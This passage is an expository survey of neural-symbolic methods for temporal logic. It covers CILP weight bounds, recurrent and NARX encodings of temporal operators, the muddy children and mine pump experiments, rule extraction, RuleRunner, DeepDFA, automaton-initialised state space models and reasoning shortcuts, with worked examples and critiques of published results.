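The parameter β sets the slope. A value of at least A_min counts as true, a value of at most −A_min counts as false, and anything in between is undecided. Let k be the number of conditions in a rule, μ the number of rules that share a head, and Max the largest k or μ in the program. A plain condition gets the weight W and a negated one −W, and every link from a hidden unit to an output unit gets W. The biases are

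- for a hidden unit: −(1 + A_min)(k − 1)W / 2
- for an output unit: (1 + A_min)(μ − 1)W / 2

These biases balance the two hardest cases. An AND unit has most difficulty coming out true when all k conditions are only just true, at A_min. It has most difficulty coming out false when one condition is only just false, at −A_min, and all the others are at 1. With this bias the total input is (W/2)·(k(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1) in the first case and exactly the negative of that in the second. For the unit's value to get past A_min, the total must exceed (1/β)·ln((1 + A_min)/(1 − A_min)). Setting k to Max and solving for W gives the condition

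W > (2/β) · (ln(1 + A_min) − ln(1 − A_min)) / (Max·(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1)

The same calculation with the signs exchanged covers the OR units.

The denominator is positive only if A_min exceeds (Max − 1)/(Max + 1). *Learning and Representing Temporal Knowledge in Recurrent Networks* (Borges, Garcez and Lamb, 2011) reverses the sign, giving the lower bound as (1 − Max)/(1 + Max), and the thesis repeats the error. Anyone who implemented the printed version could choose an A_min that does not work. With Max = 2 and A_min = 0.2, for example, two conditions that are only just true contribute 0.4W and the bias subtracts 0.6W, so the AND unit's output is negative. *A Connectionist Cognitive Model for Temporal Synchronisation and Learning* (Lamb, Borges and d'Avila Garcez, 2007) has the right sign but lets A_min equal the bound, where the weight formula divides by zero.

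### "Since" as a small network

The formula p S q ("p since q") holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and the whole formula held one step ago. As a program, this is

- p S q ← q
- p S q ← p, Y(p S q)

The longer rule has two conditions and both rules have the same head, so Max = 2 and A_min must exceed 1/3. Choose A_min = 0.5 and β = 1. The formula then requires W > 2·ln 3 / 0.5, which is about 4.39, and W = 5 will do. The bias is 0 for the one-condition rule, −3.75 for the two-condition rule and +3.75 for the output unit. These are the hardest cases for each unit:

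| Unit | Incoming values | Total input | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-condition rule | q at 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| one-condition rule | q at −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.85 |
| two-condition rule | both conditions at 0.5 | 2.5 + 2.5 − 3.75 = 1.25 | 0.55 |
| two-condition rule | one at 1, the other at −0.5 | 5 − 2.5 − 3.75 = −1.25 | −0.55 |
| output | one rule unit at 0.5, the other at −1 | 2.5 − 5 + 3.75 = 1.25 | 0.55 |
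| output | both rule units at −0.5 | −2.5 − 2.5 + 3.75 = −1.25 | −0.55 |

All the resulting values lie outside the undecided band from −0.5 to 0.5. With W = 4, the smaller totals would be ±1, giving values of about ±0.46, which are inside the band.

To run the network over time, we feed the output into a delay unit, which stores it for one step and then passes it to the input unit for Y(p S q). This input starts at −1 because the formula cannot have held before the first step.

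| Step | p | q | Delayed output | Two-condition rule | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.954 | −0.995 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.995 | −1.000 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.956 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | 0.956 | −0.963 | −0.995 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | −0.995 | −0.953 | −0.995 |

The formula becomes true at step 2, when q occurs, and p keeps it true through steps 3 and 4. It becomes false at step 5, when neither p nor q holds, and stays false when p returns at step 6 because q has not occurred again. The output unit is thus a flip-flop: q sets it, the absence of both p and q resets it, and p alone leaves it unchanged.

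The network is also robust in the sense of the noise theorems of the 1990s. Its output keeps the correct truth value even if noise shifts the delayed value by up to 0.44 at every step. The weights therefore prevent the drift on long words that Omlin and Giles saw in trained networks, though further training could change this.

### The muddy children and a network for every time step

*Reasoning about Time and Knowledge in Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2003) extended CILP to rules about what several agents know and when they know it. The test case was the muddy children puzzle. Some children have mud on their faces, and each child can see every face except her own. A caretaker announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks in repeated rounds whether any child knows that she herself is muddy. The children reason perfectly and answer truthfully.

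If only one child is muddy, she sees no other muddy face and says yes in the first round. If two are muddy, nobody can answer in the first round. Each muddy child sees one muddy face and can work out that the other child would have said yes if she had been the only muddy one, so both say yes in the second round. In general, if k children are muddy, they say yes in round k.

For three children, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give child 1 four rules that apply within a round. She knows she is muddy if she knows one of the following:

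- at least one child is muddy, and children 2 and 3 are both clean
- at least two are muddy, and child 2 is clean
- at least two are muddy, and child 3 is clean
- at least three are muddy

Two more rules link each round to the next. If no child knows in round 1 that she is muddy, child 1 knows in round 2 that at least two are muddy. If no child knows in round 2 either, child 1 knows in round 3 that all three are muddy. The other two children have corresponding rules.

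Each child has a separate CILP network for each round, so three children and three rounds require nine networks. Links between the networks of one round represent what the children see. If child 1 is muddy, for example, a unit in her network activates the unit for "child 1 is muddy" in the other two children's networks. Links from one round to the next implement the temporal rules. The units for "I know I am muddy" in all three networks of round 1 feed, with negative weights, into the unit for "at least two are muddy" in each network of round 2.

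Suppose children 1 and 2 are muddy. In round 1, child 1 knows that child 3 is clean and that at least one child is muddy, but this does not satisfy any of her rules. None of the other children's rules applies either. Since every "I know" unit is off, the links into round 2 switch on "at least two are muddy". Together with "child 3 is clean", this satisfies child 1's third rule, and she answers yes. Child 2 answers yes by the same reasoning. Child 3 sees two muddy faces, so none of her rules applies and she correctly stays silent.

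D'Avila Garcez and Lamb state a theorem that such a grid of networks computes T_P for any set of rules of this kind. They only sketch the proof, which relies on CILP's weights making hidden units behave as ANDs and output units as ORs. They report no training experiment, but note that standard algorithms can train every network in the grid.

The method became known as the connectionist temporal logic of knowledge (CTLK). It can represent a rule that applies in only one round, but the grid is not really a recurrent network because it has separate weights for each step. A rule that always holds must be copied into the network for every step, and a sequence of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 networks per agent.

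### One network for all time steps

Lamb and colleagues removed the copies in 2007. Their system, Sequential Connectionist Temporal Logic (SCTL), uses a single network and feeds its outputs back with a delay, an architecture called NARX (nonlinear autoregressive with exogenous inputs). A NARX network has a feedforward core, here a CILP network, and delay units on the inputs and on the links from outputs back to inputs. Its memory consists of the values in these delay units, each of which stands for a named atom.

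A delay unit directly provides only one temporal operator, Y. A preprocessing step expresses all other operators through Y by adding rules to the program:

| Operator | Rules added to the program |
|---|---|
| H p (always so far) | H p ← p, Y H p |
| O p (at least once so far) | O p ← p; O p ← Y O p |
| p S q (since) | p S q ← q; p S q ← p, Y(p S q) |
| X p (next) | p ← Y X p |
| G p (always from now on) | p ← G p; G p ← Y G p |
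| F p (eventually) | F p ← Y F p, ∼Y p |
| p U q (until) | q ← p U q, ∼p; p U q ← Y(p U q), ∼Y q |
| p W q (unless) | p ← p W q, ∼q; p W q ← Y(p W q), ∼Y q |

The starting values matter too. Before the first step H p counts as true, while O p and p S q count as false.

The rules for past operators compute exactly what those operators mean in temporal logic. The rules for future operators cannot, because a network that reads from left to right cannot determine whether p will always hold. Lamb and colleagues therefore treat a future formula as a commitment. Once a rule concludes G p, the added rules make p true at that step and every later one. The rules for F p carry the commitment forward until p occurs, but do not make p occur.

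An agent in the dining philosophers problem shows what such commitments are for. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. A hungry philosopher first tries to pick up the left fork, and keeps trying until she gets it. A single rule expresses this:

pickLeft W gotLeft ← hungry

The signal "hungry" may last only one step, but the commitment persists through its delay unit and makes pickLeft true in each step until gotLeft arrives.

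The translation adds delay units for each atom of the form Yⁿp, which means "p held n steps ago". If p is the head of a rule, the translation links the output unit for p to the input unit for Yⁿp through n delay units. If p is an external input, it puts a chain of n delay units on that input. If the program also derives some Yⁱp with i < n, the link starts from the output unit for Yⁱp and needs only n − i delays. In each time step, the network receives one input vector and makes passes until it reaches the fixed point, holding the external inputs and delayed values constant. It then moves to the next time step.

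A rule can refer to its own head one step earlier without making the program cyclic. In the program for "since", p S q depends on Y(p S q), whose value is already fixed when the step begins. Borges proves that the network computes the right fixed point at every step if the program is acyclic after all the rules in the table have been added. The condition covers the added rules because they can create a cycle. For example, if a program contains G p ← p, the translation adds p ← G p, and the two atoms then depend on each other. Borges and colleagues extend the result to programs that have a single supported model, which means that exactly one assignment of truth values is a fixed point.

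Such programs can also define parity, which LTL cannot. It takes two rules, with odd as a state variable:

- X odd ← a, ∼odd
- X odd ← odd, ∼a

The program is acyclic, so the theorem covers it. Rules of this form can also describe any DFA once its states are encoded as combinations of true and false. The temporal operators make a program shorter and easier to read, but its ability to count comes from the state variables.

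### Training after the translation

The theorem applies to the network as translated, before any training. Training on examples changes the weights and can override the rules the network started with, so hidden units are no longer guaranteed to act as ANDs, and values are no longer guaranteed to stay outside the undecided band.

Borges measured how much such a start helps with the dining philosophers problem by training networks to imitate agents they observed following the full set of rules. Over eight runs, networks that started with all the rules had an error below 0.1 from the outset, as expected, since the same rules generated the behaviour. Networks that started with some of the rules needed 80 passes through batches of 200 observations to reach that level, and networks with random weights needed about 156. The random-weight networks were also unstable. Their error averaged 0.08 at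 its lowest point but was 0.79 at the end of training. This is decent evidence that correct rules speed up learning, but it doesn't show what happens when an expert's rules are partly wrong.

Borges also compared SCTL with the grid of networks (CTLK) on the muddy children puzzle, with 50,000 games for each learner. He rewrote the temporal rules so that the known number of muddy children serves as the clock: if "at least two" holds and nobody has answered, then "at least three" holds in the next step. When the learners had only the rules that apply within a round, CTLK always answered correctly in the third round of the last 200 games and SCTL never did. With only the temporal rules, the results were reversed. However, a game reaches the third round only if all three children are muddy, so the correct answer there is always yes and a network can give it without any reasoning. The figures also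 come from a single run, so they suggest little more than that the better architecture depends on which rules the learner is given.

### Reading rules back out

To extract rules from a trained network, Borges and colleagues run it on a series of inputs and record, for each step, the state before, the input, and the state after. They treat positive state values as true and negative ones as false, and give each transition a confidence weight calculated from the size of the output values. They then merge and count identical transitions and drop those that are too rare or too uncertain.

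Each remaining transition becomes one rule for each state variable. The rule's conditions are the old state and the input, and its head is the variable's new value, preceded by X. If two rules differ only in whether they require c or ∼c, a single rule without c can replace them.

Borges chose this method because he distrusts extraction that analyses a network unit by unit. Suppose an output unit switches on when the sum of two hidden values exceeds 1, and an input sets both hidden values to 0.4. A unit-by-unit analysis classes both values as true and replaces them with 1, which gives a sum of 2 and switches the output on. In the real network the sum is 0.8, so the output stays off. Recording what the whole network does avoids this error, but there can be too many cases to record. With 20 state variables and 20 independent binary inputs, there are 2^40 combinations of state and input, about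 a trillion.

Borges and colleagues call their method pedagogical, the usual term for extraction that uses only inputs and outputs. Their method also reads the state units, so it is not quite black-box extraction. It closely resembles the grid method of Giles and colleagues, with a single cut, at 0, in every state unit. It adds a name for every cell, such as "methane critical, pump off", which the designers chose before training.

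However, a named cell does not necessarily behave as a single state. Borges trained SCTL on a system with three positions, left, centre and right, and a switch that moves it to a neighbouring position. From the centre, it moved left with probability p. When p was 25%, the extracted description contained only the move to the right, with a confidence of 84%. When p was 50%, it contained four transitions, each with a confidence of about 44%: to the left, to the right, to both at once, and to neither. A network with fixed weights always responds in the same way to the same numbers, so unless the weights were still changing, the cell for "centre" must have contained vectors that led to different next states.

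### The mine pump

Borges and colleagues tested the whole cycle mainly on a controller for a water pump in a mine, an example from earlier work in software engineering. The system has three state variables: CrMeth (the methane level is critical), HiWat (the water is high) and PumpOn. Six input signals switch these variables on or off, and one signal arrives per step. A variable keeps its value until a signal changes it.

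The engineer's description of the system is written for NuSMV, a model checker. Such a program examines all possible runs of a finite model and tests whether they satisfy a temporal formula. If they do not, it returns a counterexample, a run that violates the formula. The safety property for the pump was

G ¬(CrMeth ∧ HiWat ∧ PumpOn)

This means that the pump must never be on while methane is critical and the water is high. The original description violates the property, since nothing in it prevents someone from switching on the pump under those conditions.

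Borges and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from this description and used them to train a network with no built-in rules. Before training, the extracted diagram showed weak, random transitions among the eight possible states. After training, the extracted rules were similar to the original ones. In the thesis, Borges repeated the experiment with noise, sending the observed system to a random state in some of the steps. Extraction still recovered the correct model when up to 30% of the transitions were random, but average confidence fell from 97% without noise to 66% with 30% random transitions. The models with confidence below 65% were wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning in this case.

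The model checker then tested the original description and returned its first counterexample, in which the system starts with everything off, methane becomes critical, the water rises, and the pump switches on. To turn this into a training example, Borges and colleagues kept the initial state and the inputs but changed the required final state to "pump off".

Borges and colleagues gave this new example to two networks. One had learned the system from the 1,000 examples. After the additional training, its pump could be switched on only if methane was not critical and the water was not high. This network had overgeneralised badly, since a mine needs its pump when the water is high. The other network had started from the translated rules, and only its behaviour with critical methane and high water changed. They continued with this second network.

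They extracted a new description from it and ran the model checker again. It took three counterexamples in all before the extracted model satisfied the property:

| Counterexample | Order of events, starting with everything off | State just before the violation |
|---|---|---|
| first | methane critical, water high, pump on | CrMeth, HiWat |
| second | methane critical, pump on, water high | CrMeth, PumpOn |
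| third | water high, pump on, methane critical | HiWat, PumpOn |

Each signal changes one variable, so there are three states from which a single signal can lead to the forbidden one. The network had to be shown all three. It generalised over the order of earlier events, since after the first counterexample it also did not start the pump if the water had risen before the methane. But after learning not to start the pump in a dangerous state, it still did not stop a running pump when the state became dangerous.

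Two of the six rules printed for this system do not match the description given to the model checker. They are

- X HiWat ← CrMeth, ∼sLoW
- X PumpOn ← CrMeth, ∼TurnPOff

Here sLoW is the signal that switches off the high-water indicator. These rules are supposed to make the water level and the pump keep their previous state, so their first conditions should be HiWat and PumpOn. As printed, critical methane would by itself switch on both the water indicator and the pump. The thesis contains the same two rules, although its procedure for translating NuSMV descriptions produces the correct ones. The error is probably confined to the text, because the published trace of the first counterexample shows the pump off after the second event, whereas under the printed rules it would already be on.

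### Named state units and what they leave out

The pump study covered the full cycle of putting rules into a network, changing them through training, and extracting new rules, which passed model checking. But that result applies to the extracted model, and extraction discards rare and uncertain transitions. Borges and colleagues do not report how often the final model and the network agree, though with eight states and six signals they could have compared all 48 cases. The safety property also does not require the pump ever to run, so the network that did not start the pump in high water might have passed the same check sooner.

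The learning problem was also easy because every example contained the correct values of all three state variables before and after the signal. The network therefore did not have to learn what to remember, which is usually the hard part of training a recurrent network. It only had to learn a function with 48 possible inputs, each of which appears about 20 times on average in 1,000 examples. A lookup table with some way of handling the noise could have done the same.

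The designers had put the states into the network and given the state units meanings from the start. Extraction could therefore also skip the question Kolen had raised in 1993, whether the states in a description are in the network or come from the observer. An ordinary recurrent network has no unit labelled PumpOn, and the method offers no way to find one.

Borges ran into this difficulty when he trained a network on the dining philosophers problem with a list of general constraints instead of complete examples, and left it to learn the rest of the behaviour. The network learned the constraints almost perfectly. However, the extracted diagram contained many states that did not fit the intended behaviour, though the agent could not reach all of them. Even after simplification, there were six rules just for picking up the left fork. He concluded that rules can be harder to extract from a network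 that builds its own distributed representation.

Borges and colleagues call extraction the bottleneck of the approach and suspect that this is even more true for recurrent networks. They also admit that they could not fully automate the step from a counterexample to a useful training sequence, where an expert might have picked a better target than "pump off". Vannieuwenhuyze, Mimouni and Du Mouza (2026), in their survey *Temporal Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, credit the work of 2007 to 2011 with showing that such systems are feasible and can preserve certain formal guarantees of correctness. They see extending this to large, open and changing environments as the remaining challenge. The guarantees apply only to the translation from rules to weights, and no theorem in this work covers extracting rules from a trained network.

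## 2011 to 2026: temporal rules learned from observation

The mine pump network had a named unit for every state variable, and its training examples gave the correct value of each. Event logs, videos and recordings of drivers rarely come with such labels. Since 2011, researchers have built networks that learn from such data and still contain a temporal rule that people can read.

### Hidden units as weighted rules

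*A Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Agent for Online Learning and Reasoning* (de Penning, Garcez and colleagues, 2011) describes an early system, an agent that assesses learner drivers in a simulator. The agent's network is a recurrent version of a restricted Boltzmann machine. A standard restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units, with two-way links between the layers and no links within a layer. The recurrent version adds links from the hidden units at one time step to those at the next.

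Each hidden unit stands for a rule, and each visible unit for a "belief", such as the car's speed or an instructor's mark. At every step the network

1. computes the probability that each rule applies, given the current beliefs and the rules that applied one step earlier
2. samples a set of rules from these probabilities
3. infers the beliefs that these rules imply

Training reduces the difference between observed and inferred beliefs. If a belief is missing, for example because no instructor has given a mark, the network supplies its own value.

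"Since" uses the same two rules as in SCTL, but a link from the hidden unit to itself replaces the delay unit. The conditions can contain numbers that an expert does not know. In one example, a car counts as approaching an intersection if it has been moving towards the intersection since the distance between them fell below x. The network can learn x from the behaviour of different drivers.

To extract a rule, de Penning and colleagues switch on its hidden unit, switch off the others, and let the network infer the beliefs. The inferred values become thresholds. A positive weight gives the condition "at least this value", a negative weight gives "at most this value", and a weight of zero drops the belief from the rule. The same procedure samples which rules applied one step earlier. Each rule also has a confidence level.

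In the study, five students each drove five test scenarios. The simulator recorded 43 measurements every 30 milliseconds, and three driving instructors marked five skills from 0 to 100. De Penning and colleagues plot the agent's marks and the instructors' marks but give no accuracy figure. They call the experiment small and say experts still need to validate the rules.

The two rules printed in the paper are hard to use as explanations. Rule 47, with a confidence of 0.72, has 13 conditions on current beliefs and 13 on earlier rules, even after the less important beliefs were removed. Some conditions make sense for driving, such as being in second gear or higher when the score for traffic flow is at least 50.6. Others are map coordinates of a car and a cyclist, which would not apply on another road.

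Rule 13, one of the earlier rules that rule 47 requires, sets the traffic flow mark to at most 49.8. Read as plain logic, the two rules describe a mark that jumps by almost a point within 30 milliseconds. Rule 13's condition is a steering velocity of at least −57.5, which even a motionless steering wheel meets, although De Penning and colleagues also suggest that the rule connects rough steering with low marks for safety.

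The extraction method may be partly responsible. It examines each hidden unit with all the others off, but rule 47 requires 13 rules to have been active together one step earlier. An extracted rule may therefore describe a situation that never occurs when the network is running.

### RuleRunner and changes to one operator

*Neural-Symbolic Monitoring and Adaptation* (Perotti, d'Avila Garcez and Boella, 2015) kept the rule readable by limiting what training can change. Its system, RuleRunner, is a monitor that reads a sequence of events and reports whether a given LTL formula holds. It splits the formula into a tree with one node for each operator or event. Each node is a small network with one hidden unit for each entry in the operator's truth table, and its weights are set using CILP.

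A monitor has no access to future events, so the truth tables have a third value, "undecided". If the first event is c, the formula a ∨ F b ("a now, or b eventually") has a false left side and an undecided right side. The "or" node is therefore undecided, and from the next step on it depends only on its right side. The formula becomes true if b occurs later, and false if the sequence ends without a b.

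If an expert disagrees with some of the monitor's verdicts, RuleRunner can adapt the formula. It picks a node and runs the monitor on a labelled sequence. When a verdict is wrong, it works backwards from the correct verdict to find the value the node should have produced. It stores that value with the node's inputs, sets the node to that value, and moves on to the next event. It then trains the node on the stored examples. It repeats this for every other node and keeps the change that gives the best accuracy. Each entry in a truth table has its own hidden unit, so training only has to change the results of some entries, for instance from "true" to "false", and the new table can be read off directly.

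Perotti and colleagues tested this on two very small problems. In the first, a monitor for a ∨ b had to learn a ∧ b from labelled sequences. Its accuracy began at 49.9%. Changing the node for a raised it to 76.5%, changing the one for b to 73.4%, and changing the one for "or" to 100%. These figures are roughly what we would expect if the four combinations of a and b were equally common, since a ∨ b agrees with a ∧ b on two of them and b alone agrees with it on three.

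In the second problem, a monitor for a U b had to learn F b, and a change to any one of the three nodes raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 100%. At the node for a, one entry changes, so a counts as true even when it has not occurred. This gives "true until b", which is the same as F b. At the node for b, a missing b counts as undecided instead of false. At the node for "until", five entries change. All three monitors give correct verdicts, but in the first one the node named "a" no longer shows whether a has occurred.

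RuleRunner can also learn exceptions that involve new events. In an example from Perotti and colleagues, a security rule forbids a second login before a logout, but a manager wants to exempt one trusted local network. The original formula does not mention the local network, so RuleRunner adds a small subnetwork that records whether the new event is happening now, has happened before or has always happened. A new node connects this subnetwork to the tree, and training determines how RuleRunner uses it. Perotti and colleagues report no experiment on this example.

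### A differentiable automaton

RuleRunner receives a and b as ready-made events. In *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) instead use images that are not labelled with the symbols they show. An image classifier estimates the probability of each symbol, and an automaton layer turns these estimates into probabilities for the automaton's states. In their experiments, the automaton is known in advance and training changes only the classifier.

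The layer represents each symbol j by a transition matrix Mⱼ. Its rows stand for the current state and its columns for the next, with a 1 for the correct transition and 0 elsewhere. If qₜ is a row vector with the probabilities of all states after step t, and pₜ(j) is the classifier's probability for symbol j, the update is

qₜ = Σⱼ pₜ(j) · qₜ₋₁Mⱼ

The layer computes the next state for every possible symbol and weights each result by the symbol's probability. Another matrix converts the state probabilities into outputs, here "accept" and "reject". Every operation is a multiplication or a sum, so gradient descent can use the error in the final answer to train the classifier.

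This is how the layer processes three images with the three-state DFA for "some a is immediately followed by b", where q2 is the accepting state:

| Image | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | q0 | q1 | q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.044 | 0.72 |

The network accepts with probability 0.72, which is the probability that the first two images are a and b (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) plus the probability that the last two are (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). If the correct label is "accept", training can raise this total by increasing either the probability that image 2 is a b or the probability that it is an a. With these numbers, a small increase in either has the same effect, so the network can learn what image 2 shows only from other sequences.

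The matrices can also be learned, in which case a softmax function turns the weights in each row into probabilities, and a temperature controls how close these are to 0 and 1. Umili and colleagues state that the softmax makes no difference when the automaton is supplied, but this is true only at low temperatures. At temperature 1, a row with the weights 0, 0 and 1 becomes 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, so the transition is no longer deterministic. At temperature 0.1, the largest entry is 0.9999.

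The first test used 20 temporal formulas from Declare, a language for describing business processes, with handwritten 0s and 1s as the symbols. Umili and colleagues trained on all sequences of one to five symbols, with one label per sequence, and tested on sequences of 10 and 15. DeepDFA did better than LSTM, GRU and transformer networks, which had no access to the formula. It clearly beat FuzzyDFA, an earlier automaton layer based on fuzzy logic, and was slightly ahead of NeSyA, another probabilistic one. The averages include only the seven of ten runs with the best training accuracy, so they do not show how often training fails.

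The second test used surveillance videos of two people from the CAVIAR dataset. A three-state automaton describes how "meeting", "moving" and "no event" follow from short activities such as walking and from whether the people are close together. There were eight training videos and three test videos. The scores are average F1 values on the test videos over ten runs, with 1 as the maximum:

| System | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
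|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| NeSyA | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| CNN with LSTM | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| CNN with transformer | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The transformer scores 0.78 in Umili and colleagues' own table, although they write that the purely neural systems do not exceed 0.75. They compare each system at the learning rate that gave it the best test score, which favours any system whose results vary a lot. At the lowest learning rate, the transformer beat DeepDFA. The evidence that the known rule gives a large advantage is weak. It probably helps when there are only eight training videos, since the transformer reached a perfect training score at the middle rate but only 0.68 on the test videos.

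The F1 score also counts each frame separately. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues criticise this kind of evaluation because it hardly tests whether a system's labels are consistent over a whole sequence. A system could label most frames correctly and still keep switching between "meeting" and "moving".

### Learning symbols from rewards

Umili and colleagues also used the layer in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In one task, the agent moves around a grid and must visit a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door, while avoiding lava. The current image does not show which items the agent has already visited, so the agent also receives the state probabilities from the automaton layer. The automaton for the task is given, but the classifier has to learn to recognise items such as the pickaxe. Each automaton state has a reward, and the classifier learns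 by predicting these rewards.

They compared this agent with a recurrent network given only the rewards, and with an agent given both the automaton and the correct symbol for every position. When rewards reflected how close the automaton was to its goal, the DeepDFA agent performed nearly as well as the agent given the automaton and symbols, especially when it received its coordinates instead of an image. The recurrent network learned worse strategies.

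When the agent was rewarded only for completing the task, all three did worse. On tasks without forbidden items, DeepDFA was only slightly better than the recurrent network. Umili and colleagues attribute this to such rewards giving little information about the symbols. If the task is to visit three items in any order, an unsuccessful episode gives no information about them, and a successful one shows only that the last item visited was one of the three. Forbidden items are easier to learn because they bring an immediate penalty.

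### State space models that start as automata

An automaton can also serve as a starting point that training is free to change. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, did this with linear state space models, which are recurrent networks of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ  yₜ = Cxₜ

Here xₜ is the hidden state, uₜ the input and yₜ the output. If uₜ contains only the current symbol, such a model cannot reproduce even the three-state DFA using one vector per state. The symbols b and c both lead from q0 back to q0, so Bu must be the same for both. Then b and c must also lead from q1 to the same state, but in the DFA b leads from q1 to q2 and c leads from q1 to q0.

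Fishell and colleagues avoid this by combining the current state and the current symbol in the input uₜ. Each state-symbol pair has its own position in uₜ and its own column in B. They set A to the identity matrix, which keeps the old state, and each column of B to the new state minus the old one. For q1 and b, the column is (0, −1, 1), which changes (0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1). C maps each state to its output. They prove that this construction reproduces any Moore machine, a DFA with an output for each state.

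The proof is correct, but it relies heavily on the combined input, which multiplies the state by the symbol, as the second-order networks of the 1990s did. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary linear state space model can simulate every automaton.

Before using the construction, Fishell and colleagues compared three ways of learning automata from SYNTCOMP, a collection of benchmark problems for building controllers from temporal specifications. L*, Angluin's query algorithm, learned 77.3% of the systems perfectly. RPNI, which learns from a fixed set of sequences, learned 56.0% perfectly, and state space models with random initial weights learned 33.3%.

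They conclude that the state space models need orders of magnitude more data, but they count every pass through the 9,000 training sequences as 9,000 new samples. A model that trains for 700 passes therefore counts as having used 6.3 million samples, while RPNI received between 5,000 and 30,000 sequences. L* also had an advantage because it could query the original system.

One model learned to reproduce its system's outputs on all test sequences. When Fishell and colleagues grouped its hidden states, the groups only partly matched the automaton's states, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They conclude that training does not recover the automaton's structure. However, they grouped the states using only two principal components, and the structure may lie in the components they left out.

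The main experiment used arbiters, controllers that decide which client may use a shared resource. Fishell and colleagues added a rule that no client may receive more than three grants above the average. They initialised a state space model from the original arbiter, added small random values to the zeros in its matrices, and trained it on the new behaviour. The rule requires only finite memory, although they argue that it requires unlimited memory and is therefore beyond any finite automaton. It limits how far the clients' totals can drift apart. With two clients, neither can be more than six grants ahead of the other, so an automaton has only 13 possible differences to track. The number of cases grows with more clients but stays finite.

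These models reached 90% accuracy 243 passes earlier on average than models with random weights (p = 0.0122). For an arbiter with five clients, the initialised model was almost perfect after 300 passes, while the random one reached only 60% after 950. The comparison isolates the effect of the initial weights only if both models received the combined input. The method also needs a lot of memory, because the input has a position for every pair of state and symbol, and the number of symbols doubles with each additional client signal. Some runs with five and six clients ran out of memory on a 10 GB graphics card.

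The four systems differ in how much of the rule comes from data:

| System | Source of the rule | What training changes | Rule after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-machine agent | data, with optional expert rules | all rules and their weights | approximate, through extraction |
| RuleRunner | an expert's formula | one operator or event at a time | readable in the truth tables |
| DeepDFA, as tested in 2026 | a known formula or automaton | the image classifier | unchanged |
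| initialised state space model | an existing automaton | all matrices | not tested |

### Reasoning shortcuts

DeepDFA's automaton stays readable because training cannot change it, but the names of its symbols may still be misleading. Suppose the rule is F a ∧ F b, "eventually a and eventually b", and the classifier calls every a "b" and every b "a". A sequence contains both symbols after the swap exactly when it contained both before, so the network always gives the correct answer, and no further sequences labelled under this rule can reveal the mistake.

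*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls such errors reasoning shortcuts, meaning that the network predicts the right labels from wrongly identified concepts. In its example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If the car's "red light" detector responds to both, the car still stops whenever it should. But if the rule changes so that in an emergency the car may ignore red lights when there are no pedestrians, it mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and drives on. The car's explanations are wrong even before the rule changes, and a formal proof that it stops for "pedestrians" would not guarantee that it stops for real ones.

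How many shortcuts there are depends on the formula. With three symbols there are 27 ways to assign a name to each, if the classifier is consistent and may use the same name more than once. Some formulas rule out all but the correct one:

| Formula | Assignments that fit every sequence | Example of an undetectable error |
|---|---|---|
| F(a ∧ X b) | 1 | none |
| F a ∧ F b | 2 | swapping a and b |
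| F a | 4 | calling every c "b" |

The order in the first formula distinguishes a from b, but only with enough training data. If the only sequences were ab, which the rule accepts, and cc, which it rejects, the classifier could label every c as "a", or every c as "b", and still get both sequences right. Adding cb and ac, which the rule also rejects, excludes both mistakes.

*Neural Reward Machines* (2024), an earlier paper by Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, calls the shortcuts that remain with unlimited data "unremovable" and gives an algorithm for finding them. No finite set of examples covers every case of a temporal rule, because any sequence can be made longer. A DFA can still be checked exactly by renaming the symbols on its transitions and testing whether the new automaton accepts the same language.

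If an agent must visit n items in any order, there are n! ways to assign the names to the items without changing any verdict, and only one is correct. For the pickaxe, lava and door task there are six. The agent can also mix up symbols that do not matter to the task. More frequent rewards do not help, because they depend only on how many items are still missing. An agent that confused the door with the pickaxe could earn as much reward as one that recognised both, so a high reward is no evidence that an agent has learned the right symbols. Marconato and colleagues also report very many shortcuts for temporal formulas that are common in reinforcement learning.

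### Remedies and tests on temporal tasks

According to Marconato and colleagues, shortcuts depend on the rule, the training data, the concepts the network can learn, and the loss function. The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the F a ∧ F b example, a single image labelled as an a would expose the swap, provided the classifier is consistent. Another option is to train the same classifier on several tasks. For example, adding the rule F(a ∧ F b), "a and later b", would also expose the swap, since ab satisfies this rule and ba does not.

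Other methods change the training objective, for example by requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts. This can discourage a classifier from giving two different symbols the same name, but it does not prevent a swap, because the swapped names carry just as much information. Another approach is to warn users about shortcuts without removing them. If several networks solve the task equally well but disagree about which images show an a, none of their names should be trusted without further checks. Marconato and colleagues consider finding effective remedies that need little manual labelling an open problem.

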